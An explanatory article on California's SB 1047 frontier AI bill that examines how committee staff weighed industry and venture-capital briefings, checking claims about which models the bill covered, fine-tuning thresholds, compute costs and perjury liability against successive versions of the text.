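# Industry and venture-capital briefings against frontier AI bills, and how legislative staff weighed them

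## The bills, the groups that brief against them and the staff who read the briefings

A frontier AI bill places safety duties on the developers of the most capable and costly general-purpose AI models. Several American states have taken up such bills since 2024. Each time, business groups, investors and AI companies have lobbied lawmakers against the bill through counter-briefings (letters, memos, meetings and campaign pages). Safety advocates send briefings in its favour. Legislative staff receive mostly unreviewed claims from both sides, meaning statements of fact, law or prediction that no independent party has checked.

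On 3 June 2024 the California Assembly referred one of these bills, Senate Bill 1047, to its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard it on 18 June. Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney, the staff who signed the committee's analysis, had fifteen days to prepare it. In California, committee consultants write these analyses, which explain a bill and each side's arguments to members before a hearing, and also negotiate amendments. By the time Sharp and Tosney finished, 62 organisations had registered a position. The committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), runs to 36 pages, much of it redrafted bill text. At the hearing the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, apologised for the short timeline and said staff had been sending emails "long into the night", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing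 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied to "covered models". The June version defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of the computing used in training) at a cost above $100 million. It also included models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Staff estimated that the main threshold was roughly ten times the computing used to train any model that existed at the time.

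Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that named the tests it would run. Before using or releasing the finished model, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and put reasonable safeguards in place. Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be a serious crime for a person. Other harms of comparable gravity counted too. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such a harm remained.

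A developer would also have to certify its compliance every year while the model stayed in use, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2028 it would need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before it could use or release a model. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the paperwork. The Attorney General could sue for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The bill would also protect whistleblowers, make operators of large computing clusters identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

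SB 1047 changed a good deal between drafts, so readers of any briefing on it need to know which version the briefing addresses. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the spring version, which had no $100 million floor and could still cover a model below the FLOP threshold if its performance was similar. A developer could avoid most duties through a "positive safety determination", a finding that the model had no hazardous capability. Later drafts called this the "limited duty exemption", and the Assembly privacy committee removed it in June.

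The votes up to July come from LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), a legislative tracking service, and the later steps from Tech Policy Press (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
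| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Bill goes to the Assembly floor with major amendments | |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the amended bill | 30–9 |
| 29 September | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes the bill | |

The August amendments replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, dropped the Frontier Model Division, limited the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm, and adjusted the fine-tuning threshold. They also lowered the standard of caution from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". At least one change went against the industry. Outside audits would start in 2026, two years earlier than in the June version, according to the digest of the final text in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). Despite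 the concessions, Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August.

Two similar bills followed. Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it that September. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, which also centres on written safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

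### Who wrote to the committee

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside organisation that promotes it, and its "author" is the legislator who carries it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Encode Justice is a youth movement that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy and was interested in the bill mostly because of market concentration and CalCompute. The bill had 36 other registered supporters, including AI safety research groups, small AI companies, the state council of the Service Employees International Union and a couple of venture firms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered support if the author amended the bill.

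The committee's list of outright opponents had 19 names, almost all of them associations. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the general business groups and wrote on behalf of a coalition. The technology trade associations included TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association were also listed, though they have no obvious stake in frontier models. Their presence probably reflects the reach of business coalitions in Sacramento more than any concern about AI, so a consultant doesn't learn much from counting the names on either side.

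That June list includes no frontier model developers and none of the venture firms that became the bill's loudest critics. They wrote separately, many of them to Wiener or to the public. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published an open letter. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Wiener answered the letter and statements from the startup incubator Y Combinator, calling them "inaccurate, inflammatory". Y Combinator circulated a letter signed by more than 130 startup founders. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported that Meta, Google and Microsoft each sent lawmakers long letters. Anthropic took a middle position, offering support in exchange for amendments that included removing the Frontier Model Division.

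Think tanks usually work by publishing, and none was among the registered opponents in June, but their papers still reach the file. Sharp and Tosney reprinted a passage from the Center for New American Security, a Washington policy institute, arguing that waiting for concrete harms would mean regulating too late. This claim favoured the bill, and it was also unreviewed when it arrived.

### How a consultant works

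Much of a consultant's first information comes from the bill's author, who has the most interest in it. Under the procedures of a California State Assembly committee other than the privacy committee, staff start by sending the author a worksheet to complete. Everyone else writes in through an online portal. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's current rules, in *Welcome to Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, set a deadline of noon eleven days before the hearing for the author's amendments and noon a week before it for letters to be reflected in the analysis. For a hearing on June 18, 2024, amendments would have been due by June 7 and letters by June 11.

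Letters arrive before the committee publishes the amendments it wants, so a letter that was accurate when sent can be out of date by the time members read it. Sharp and Tosney quoted CalChamber's complaint about the limited duty exemption in the same passage where they explained why the exemption was being removed. Another committee requires letters to reflect the most recent version of a bill, according to the California State Assembly's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. That rule helps with letters about old drafts, but not with amendments the committee has not yet published.

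Bill analyses follow a fairly fixed format. The one for SB 1047 opens with a synopsis, then lists the bill's provisions in 26 numbered points and sets out existing law. The comments follow, with background, the author's statement and the reasons for each proposed amendment. The "arguments in support" and "arguments in opposition" sections, which are excerpts from letters, come near the end, followed by the lists of names. The comments carry more authority because they reflect a consultant's judgment. In the arguments sections, staff only pass on what a group wrote, so a claim there hasn't necessarily been checked, even though it appears in an official document. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, the counterpart committee in the Senate, says in its *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* that staff may reprint, summarise, quote or cite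 whatever people send.

The consultant isn't neutral either, because committee staff work for the chair. The SB 1047 analysis takes a side in its first pages, where staff write that they want to "set the record straight" and call the bill's requirements "not onerous". They may well have been right, but the analysis is still the work of well-informed people employed by one of the participants.

Staff do all this for many bills at once. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) lists 90 bills referred that year and 83 heard, over nine hearings, with a staff of two consultants and a secretary. That comes to about 41 analyses per consultant, if the two split them evenly. The work also comes in bunches. One agenda in July 2025 had 16 bills, and Bauer-Kahan opened that meeting by remarking that most of the room had been together less than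 twelve hours earlier, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* lists the same two consultants and a total of 96 bills for 2024, the year of SB 1047. The Legislature passed about 1,200 bills that year, according to CalMatters (2024).

Figures on technical training are scarcer, and the committee's staffing is the best guide. Neither summary lists Sharp among the consultants, but in March 2026 Bauer-Kahan welcomed him back to the committee as "our former science fellow", now a senior consultant, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Committee Staff* page for 2026 lists three consultants and one fellow from the California Council on Science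 and Technology, which places scientists in legislative offices. The committee handles most of the state's AI bills but may have one or two people with a scientific background, and some of them stay only for a fellowship.

Staff doubted that a developer could vouch for a model's safety after any fine-tuning below the 3 × 10^25 threshold, so they compared quantities of training data. According to leaked specifications, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). OpenAI's own guidance indicated that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, 65 million times fewer. The comparison raised a real problem with the threshold that neither side's excerpted letters mention. Staff had the skill to identify the problem, but their figure for GPT-4 came from a Twitter post. They noted that it might be unreliable,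 and they had no better source.

The hearing adds little scrutiny. Each side gets two main witnesses with two minutes apiece, so a bill as large as SB 1047 got eight minutes of prepared testimony. Other supporters and opponents may give only their name, affiliation and position. Members then ask questions, which were the most useful part of the SB 1047 hearing but also showed how little time anyone had had to prepare. Ronak Daylami, CalChamber's witness, said she was still reviewing the committee's amendments. When Bauer-Kahan asked how the bill compared with the European Union's AI Act, Daylami said she had been told it went further in some respects, but her side had not had time to do the analysis. The vice chair, Joe Patterson, praised the staff's work and said he had not yet been able to take in all the stakeholders' views.

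### Four kinds of claim

Because consultants have so little time, it matters which claims in a briefing they can check quickly. Claims about a bill fall into four kinds, and the 18 June hearing included examples of each.

Some claims are about what a bill's text says. Anyone with the current version can check these in minutes, and supporters' claims need checking as much as opponents'. Wiener told members that only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, and only after a catastrophic harm had happened. He was right about who could sue but overstated the limit on when. According to the committee's summary, the Attorney General could also seek an injunction or a shutdown order if there was an imminent risk to public safety.

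Another question was how courts and regulators would apply the bill's wording. Wiener argued that the bill's liability was far narrower than the ordinary tort law AI developers already faced, but he admitted that the tort law was "probably a little unsettled" and that the bill would leave it in place. Settling a point like that takes a lawyer and precedent, not just another reading of the bill, and sometimes no court has ruled. Bauer-Kahan told the witnesses that her committee was deferring to the Assembly Judiciary Committee on liability, for jurisdictional reasons. Her staff did catch one legal problem. Under the draft, developers had to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models. After consulting a dictionary, staff concluded that this arguably required only an effort, so they replaced it with a plain prohibition.

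Claims about what is technically possible need to be checked with someone who has done the work. Daylami called the bill's pre-training requirements impossible. Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was there to address part of the question, the testing of finished models. METR takes no position on legislation, though Painter came at Wiener's invitation. His impression was that such testing took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, a single-digit percentage of a $100 million training run. This was one expert's spoken estimate for the models of the day, but it was better evidence than an unsupported claim of impossibility. It did not cover the shutdown requirement, which Daylami had singled out.

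Predictions are the hardest claims to check. Daylami worried that companies would choose to develop AI in neighbouring states, and Wiener said the bill would not impede innovation "in any way". No document could have confirmed either prediction. Staff can still ask how the predicted outcome would come about, how similar forecasts have turned out, and whether the prediction rests on a premise that is easier to check. Wiener's immediate reply, that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California wherever they built the model, is a claim staff can check against the bill's text.

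Real testimony mixes these kinds of claims. The opposition's other main witness came from a San Diego company that makes weather forecasts for farms and wineries. He told the committee that he would be liable if someone used his forecast to pick a dry day for starting a forest fire, and that California's AI innovation could dry up. He also conceded that the bill would not cover his present model, though he could imagine spending $100 million on training one day. A consultant could confirm that the present model was exempt by checking the bill's definition of a covered model. The Judiciary Committee's lawyers were the ones to assess whether a developer is liable for a forecast that helps an arsonist. No one in the room could check whether innovation would dry up.

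## Checking claims about whom a bill covers and what it requires

To check a claim about whom a bill covers or what it requires, a consultant finds the version of the bill that the briefing describes and copies out the clause the claim is based on. The consultant then reads the definitions, since a clause that begins "a developer shall" is unclear until one knows who counts as a developer. Finally, the consultant checks whether the claim still holds in the current version.

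Finding the version of SB 1047 that a letter describes takes some care, since the heading of the final text lists ten sets of amendments between 20 March and 22 August 2024. If the letter doesn't date the version, its terms and citations can still help identify it. A complaint about a "positive safety determination" probably refers to a text from before 16 April, when an amendment changed the name to "limited duty exemption". A citation of section 22602(e) for the definition of a covered model refers to a text later than 5 June, because until then that definition was in subdivision (f).

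Amended versions also show deleted words struck through beside their replacements, and a plain-text copy loses the strike-through. In such a copy, the title of the California Legislature's 16 April version reads *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Models Act* (2024), with both the old word "Systems" and its replacement, "Models". Its most disputed sentence reads "shall may determine". "Shall" creates a duty and "may" gives an option, so a reader who picks the wrong verb will misread what the bill requires.

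These are the provisions that the two disputes below turn on.

| Version (2024) | Newly trained models covered | Fine-tuned models | Safety finding before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to early April | Above 10^26 FLOP, or enough computing to expect similar performance | Any modified copy is a "derivative" | Developer "shall determine whether it can make" one |
| 16 April | Same | Same | Developer "may determine whether" the model is exempt |
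| 5 June | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | No longer a derivative if fine-tuning used over 25 percent of the original's training computing | Same as 16 April |
| Committee amendments of 18 June | Same as 5 June | A new covered model, if someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Exemption abolished |
| Final text, August | Same as 5 June | Same as 18 June, but the fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million | None |

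### The "catch-22"

The coalition led by CalChamber told the Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 would stop developers from training frontier models. According to its letter, a developer would have to make a positive safety determination before training, which meant ruling out that the model had a hazardous capability. The coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet.

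The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff quoted the passage in their analysis for the 2 April hearing and then rejected it. They wrote that the bill required developers to "determine whether" they could make the determination before training, not to actually make it. Staff thought most developers would find that they couldn't, given how powerful and unpredictable these models were, and would then train the model under safeguards.

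The bill's wording supports the staff. Under the 8 April text, a developer could make the determination before training by comparing the planned model with a reference model. The planned model had to score lower on all the relevant benchmarks and be no more capable in general. The reference could be a model that was both too small for the bill to cover and "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or one that already had a determination. A company some way behind the leaders might pass this test, though one building the world's most capable model could not.

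A developer that couldn't qualify for an exemption had to meet the bill's security, shutdown and safety protocol requirements before it could start training. After training, it had to test the model and could try again to qualify. If it failed a second time, it could still release the model with reasonable safeguards, provided no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, set out the same process in a flowchart, with the bill's requirements applying to the training of covered models that had no exemption.

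Another clause makes the coalition's reading hard to defend. A developer that made an honest mistake in its early finding stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. The drafters evidently expected the early finding to be a forecast that training might prove wrong. The bill as introduced already asked developers to determine whether they could make the finding, so the coalition was not working from an older, harsher draft.

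Senate staff's reply to the coalition left out one duty, though staff listed it in their summary of the bill. A developer without a determination had to refrain from training a model if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. This was the only provision that could have stopped a training run, and it too required a judgment about a model that didn't exist. The coalition would have had a better argument if it had started with this clause. Even so, the clause did not create a catch-22. The developer had to judge whether the risk was unreasonable, which is a much easier standard to meet than ruling out a dangerous capability, and could reduce the risk with safeguards.

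The staff's answer had little effect on the claim. On 5 April, three days after the hearing, CalChamber (2024) told its members that the bill would require developers "to make a positive safety determination before initiating training". On 16 April Wiener's amendments changed "shall determine" to "may determine", which made the determination optional. The 5 June text loosened the bill further, so that a developer needed only "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability, and it specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

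CalChamber's letter to the Assembly used the exemption's new name but repeated the old argument, including the statement that the bill "requires developers to make the determination" before training. MultiState, a neutral firm that tracks state legislation, made a similar mistake. Its *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* said in June that the bill would "require" developers to determine whether they qualified for the exemption. The text had changed to "may" about two months earlier.

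This time staff agreed with the coalition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis says that developers "are asked to make this assessment before a model has been trained", calls this confusing, and uses the CalChamber passage to explain why it "puts developers in an impossible position". Staff reprinted pages of background from the Senate analysis and said they would not revisit the issues it covered, but they didn't mention that it had rebutted this argument.

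Senate staff correctly described what their version of the bill required, but Assembly staff misread theirs. The June text was further from a catch-22 than the March text because a developer could now skip the determination entirely. Assembly staff had a better argument about policy. They said that if models above a certain size are risky enough to regulate, it makes little sense to let developers exempt some of them on their own word. That argument doesn't depend on the catch-22, and it would have been enough to justify removing the exemption.

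CalChamber can't have wanted this outcome. Its argument helped to remove an exemption that spared developers work, and after the amendment every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and assess the risks. Developers behind the frontier lost the most, because they were the ones who could have qualified for the exemption by comparison. But the same amendments also replaced the ban on training under unreasonable risk with a duty to take "other reasonable measures" against such risks. That change did more than removing the exemption to address the fear that the bill would stop training, though staff didn't discuss it in their comments.

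### "It applies to startups"

On 2 August 2024 a16z, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener to dispute his statement that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The letter addresses the text of 3 July, which kept the definitions from the June committee amendments. It makes several claims about startups, which vary a good deal in quality.

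The letter is right that the July text had no cost floor for fine-tuning, so Wiener's "only" was inaccurate. Assembly staff had made the same error in June, when they wrote that the bill's requirements "only impact models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train". The omission had a limited effect because the clause applied only to companies that fine-tuned a covered model, which had already cost someone $100 million. But a company that spent much less on fine-tuning could still have fallen under the bill's duties.

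The letter then argues that anyone who takes a covered model and "modifies it in any way will be subject to the law". It bases this on the definition of a "covered model derivative", which did include copies with modifications other than fine-tuning and set no minimum size or cost for them. Foley's *California Dreamin’* (2024), a law firm's summary of the July version, describes the definition in the same way. But that definition determined which models the bill concerned, and the duties fell on developers. MultiState's *States Grapple with Defining AI “Developers”* quotes the definition from that summer, under which a developer was a person who performed the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or by "fine-tuning an existing covered model", with enough computing power.

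A startup did not become a developer by connecting a covered model to its own software or fine-tuning it for a few thousand dollars. The company that had trained the original model remained responsible for the startup's copy. This arrangement has awkward consequences for open-weight models (see "Checking the claim that a bill would end open-source AI"). The claim about startups would have been more plausible under the 5 June text, which defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model. But that text also excluded people who built applications on someone else's model, and it exempted derivatives from most duties.

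The third claim is that the fine-tuning clause would soon catch a large number of companies, because at least three existing models already exceeded its threshold. A footnote names them as Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, by estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4. This is a misreading, because the figures for those models are for their total training. The clause counted only the computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. A company would have had to fine-tune such a model with another 3 × 10^25 FLOP to come under the clause. Assembly staff believed in June that no model had reached 10^26 FLOP. None of the three models in the footnote was covered, either through its original training or through fine-tuning.

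The letter also predicts that the number of covered models would "at least triple within the year", but that number was zero, so tripling it would still give zero. It reports that the number of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP rose from fewer than 10 in 2021 to more than 40 in 2023, but 10^23 is a thousandth of the bill's main threshold of 10^26. Its most useful figure is that the computing used to train models was growing 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a developer using 3 × 10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 in about ten months. This suggests that the bill would soon have covered the largest developers, as intended, but it is little evidence about startups.

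The mistake is easy to make, because summaries by people with no reason to mislead contain the same gap. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), a law firm's briefing, lists "fine-tuning" above the threshold as the second way to be covered but doesn't say that the starting model must be covered too. The Assembly analysis states this condition correctly on page 3, but on page 15 it describes it as fine-tuning "an existing model". A consultant who worked from either paraphrase could have accepted a16z's claim in good faith, because both leave out the word "covered", which is in the clause itself.

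The footnote also counts against the staff's estimate that the main threshold was about ten times the computing used to train any existing model. If two or three models were above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold was at most about three times the computing used for the largest one. Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 were already out by the June hearing, though Llama 3.1 was not.

### What the thresholds cost

The letter's remaining claim about coverage is that the $100 million floor was "largely meaningless", since even early-stage startups had training costs that "routinely exceed" it. This one needs arithmetic as well as reading. The bill counted the cost of the computing used to train one model, at average cloud prices. Salaries, data and offices didn't count. The cost can be estimated as

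cost = training FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per chip per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Many developers were renting Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024. It is reasonable to assume that one H100 cost $2 to $3 an hour and did about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second in a large training run, or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per hour.

| Threshold | Chip-hours | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (new model) | 69 million | $139 million | $208 million |
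| 3 × 10^25 FLOP (fine-tuning) | 21 million | $42 million | $63 million |

These figures are rough but good enough to test the letter's claim. If the chips ran half as efficiently, the costs would double. A company that owned its chips might pay less than the cloud price, but the bill used the cloud price either way. On the same assumptions, $100 million buys between about 5 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so a startup that spent that much on training one model would probably have appeared on a16z's own list of models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The list has three models, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which is an early-stage startup.

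As evidence, the letter cites the many AI startups, including several in a16z's portfolio, that had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But a company may spend that money over several years on many models, most of them small, so the amount raised does not show the cost of a single training run. Some well-funded startups might eventually have trained a covered model, and the worry was fair for them, but the letter's use of "routinely" was not justified.

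The letter also appeals to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. It argues that as computing became cheaper, more and more startups would cross the thresholds, much as export controls written for 1990s supercomputers would now cover a smartphone. This was wrong for newly trained models, because the bill covered them only if they met both a 10^26 FLOP threshold and a $100 million cost threshold. The cost threshold hardly mattered at 2024 prices, since any model above 10^26 FLOP would have cost more than $100 million. But once a chip-hour cost less than about $1.44, a 10^26 FLOP model would fall below $100 million and the bill would no longer cover it. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a supporter's explanation of the final text, Zvi points out that the FLOP threshold could only remove models from coverage.

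The argument held for fine-tuning, though. The price of 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, $42 million or more in 2024, would have kept falling, and with no cost floor, the clause would have applied to smaller and smaller companies. The Frontier Model Division could also have changed the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027. The letter's claim that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on such changes is too strong. The June amendments told the Division to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to target the models that posed the greatest risk. They also barred it from changing the $100 million floor, but fine-tuning had no such floor, so a startup could rely only on the regulator's judgment.

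The August amendments fixed this. Under the final text, fine-tuning produced a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The new cost floor made no difference at 2024 prices, when that much fine-tuning cost at least $40 million. It would have started to matter if a chip-hour fell below about 48 cents or a regulator sharply cut the FLOP threshold. The bill's supporters therefore gave up almost nothing at the time, and the change addressed the one part of the startup claim that the bill's text supported.

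Raising the threshold for fine-tuning leaves the original developer responsible for more retraining by others, because the developer remains responsible for any model fine-tuned below it. Assembly staff had already doubted in June whether the original developer could answer for so much of it. Their concern suggested a lower threshold, whereas a16z wanted one that protected the companies that fine-tune. A consultant who accommodates either side should expect the other to object.

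The weather-forecasting witness at the 18 June hearing, whose own model was exempt, argued that the bill's costs would still reach small firms indirectly. This would probably happen through prices, since many startups build on models they rent from large developers. The argument is a prediction about what those developers would charge, so no definition in the bill can settle it. The best evidence before the committee was Painter's single-digit percentage for the cost of testing. Spread over all the customers of a large model, that cost would probably add little to what a startup pays, though Painter's figure left out audits, security and legal work.

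Andreessen Horowitz's letter describes another indirect effect, which is that businesses would suddenly lose access to a model they relied on if the Attorney General obtained an order to shut it down. The bill allowed such an order only after harm or under an imminent threat to public safety, so the risk to a startup was real but probably small.

### Where the opponents were right about the drafting

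Opponents did better when they complained that the bill was unclear. Their strongest example was the similar-performance test in the spring definition of a covered model. The test compared models with those from 2024 on "commonly used" benchmarks. CalChamber's coalition said there was "little to no certainty" about what the test meant in practice. Senate staff conceded that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

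This clause also gave the startup claim its strongest support, several months before a16z's letter. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a model matching the 2024 standard would have become steadily cheaper to train, and the spring text had no cost floor to exempt small companies. In April, an opponent could fairly say that the bill might cover startups within a few years. The 5 June amendments deleted the clause and added the $100 million floor, so the claim was much weaker by the time a16z made it.

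The coalition was also right about "covered guidance". The spring text required developers to implement all of it, including industry best practices, standards "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts", and the output of unnamed standard-setting organisations. Wiener answered that the field was moving too fast to list the right guidance in advance. Staff accepted that the vagueness was deliberate but still called the language "arguably overly vague", and added that the bill used "reasonable" in a great many places. On 16 April Wiener narrowed the definition to guidance from two government bodies and the practices of comparable developers. The June committee amendments dropped the term, and developers then only had to "consider" applicable guidance.

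Some gaps favoured the industry, and opponents had less reason to point them out. Assembly staff noticed that the 5 June text excluded "a computing cluster" from the definition of a developer, and wondered whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying a cluster and training its next model there. They also found that a developer could copy its own model to other machines and call the copy an exempt derivative. The June amendments closed both gaps. Foley noticed another in the July text, which restricted commercial and public use of a risky model but did not mention use inside the company. The final text covered any use except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance.

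Late amendments can create new problems, as the $10 million floor did. The drafters added it to the definition of a covered model, where it made sense, but also to the definition of a derivative. As a result, the final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Under the literal wording, a copy fine-tuned for $1,000 is neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative, although cheap fine-tuning is by far the most common kind and was what had worried the Assembly staff. Such a copy might still count under another heading, for instance if someone combined it with other software. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, summarised the clause as applying to fine-tuning with "at least" 3 × 10^25 FLOP, when that figure is actually the maximum. The drafters probably meant cheap fine-tunes to count as derivatives,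 but a court would have had to choose between that intention and the literal wording.

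## Checking the claim that developers could go to jail

SB 1047 required AI companies to file certain documents "under penalty of perjury", and perjury is a felony in California. Every version of the claim that the bill could send developers to jail comes from that phrase. The versions differ widely on what a developer would have to do to be jailed, so a consultant has to check the conduct each one describes as well as the punishment.

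### How the wording grew

The mildest version of the claim came from CalChamber's coalition, which wrote that developers would face "harsh penalties, including potential criminal liability". Staff quoted this in their analysis for the 18 June hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The statement was accurate, though the coalition didn't specify the crime. CalChamber's witness, Laura Bennett, went further at the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July. She said the bill made developers "guarantee that they can prevent certain harms" or face criminal and civil liability, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

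Andreessen Horowitz published its version of the claim on 19 June in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with one of its partners, Midha (2024). The introduction warns that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new regulator "could land a developer in jail for perjury". That is right if the misrepresentation is deliberate. Later in the interview, Midha objects to criminal liability for developers "when downstream users do something bad", and says no rational founder would "risk jail time". A reader could easily confuse the penalty for lying to a regulator with liability for a stranger's misuse of a model.

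Y Combinator's letter said, without mentioning lying, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) quoted this claim to rebut it in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. The most extreme wording came from a critic in the wider debate, quoted in Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), who wrote that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to jail people "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

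### What an officer had to swear to

A consultant can check any of these versions by searching the bill for the word "perjury". In June 2024, that search would have found these documents.

| Sworn document | Text of 5 June | Committee amendments of 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate that a planned model qualifies for the limited duty exemption | Due before training, if the developer claimed the exemption | Abolished |
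| Certificate of compliance on release | Due within 30 days of release, with test methods and results | Due within 30 days of first release |
| Annual certificate of compliance | Signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior | Same signatory, who must also describe how they checked compliance |

Only a person who signs a sworn document can commit perjury in it. A senior executive had to sign the annual certificate, so it did not expose an engineer who wrote code for the model to a perjury charge. Y Combinator's phrase "AI software developers" obscures this because "developer" ordinarily means a programmer, whereas the bill's developers were in practice companies.

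In the annual certificate, the officer had to describe the critical harms that the model "may reasonably cause or enable" and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. The officer did not have to promise that the model was safe, and could correctly write that it might help with a cyberattack and that the safeguards might not stop it. Bennett told the Judiciary Committee nearly the opposite of what the text said, claiming that developers had to certify under penalty of perjury "that a model will not lead to certain outcomes", even if a third party interfered.

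The certificate did involve a judgment about safety in one respect. The officer also certified compliance with the whole section, which banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anyone who signed for a released model was therefore swearing, by implication, that the remaining risk was not unreasonable, and well-informed people could disagree about that. Opponents would have had a better argument if they had cited this clause, but neither CalChamber's testimony nor the investors' letters did.

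The certificate for the limited duty exemption came nearest to a promise of safety. After the Senate vote in May, the policy writer Dean Ball called it "criminal liability paperwork" in Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047* and said it would make developers criminally liable for what their users did. Under the bill, the developer had to swear to the basis for its decision, not to what users would later do. A company could also decline the exemption, as Ball acknowledged, and the bill excused honest errors that the company reported in time. Midha's interview, published the day after the committee abolished this certificate, still included the claim that founders would have to certify their models before training began.

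### What counts as perjury

Under California's Penal Code, a person commits perjury by wilfully stating as true a material matter they know to be false, either under oath or in a document signed under penalty of perjury. A conviction carries a sentence of two, three or four years, usually in a county jail. Another provision treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowingly false one. This matters for officers who sign without checking, but neither Wiener nor Andreessen Horowitz mentioned it in their letters. Someone who sincerely believes a mistaken statement still has a defence.

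Suppose that a chief technology officer certifies that her company's tests found no sign that its model could help anyone attack a power grid, and that she considers the remaining risk low. A year later, someone uses the model to attack a power grid. She believed what she signed, so she has not committed perjury, however great the damage. Y Combinator described this case, and its claim that the developer could go to jail is false. The Attorney General might bring a civil suit against the company if its precautions fell short.

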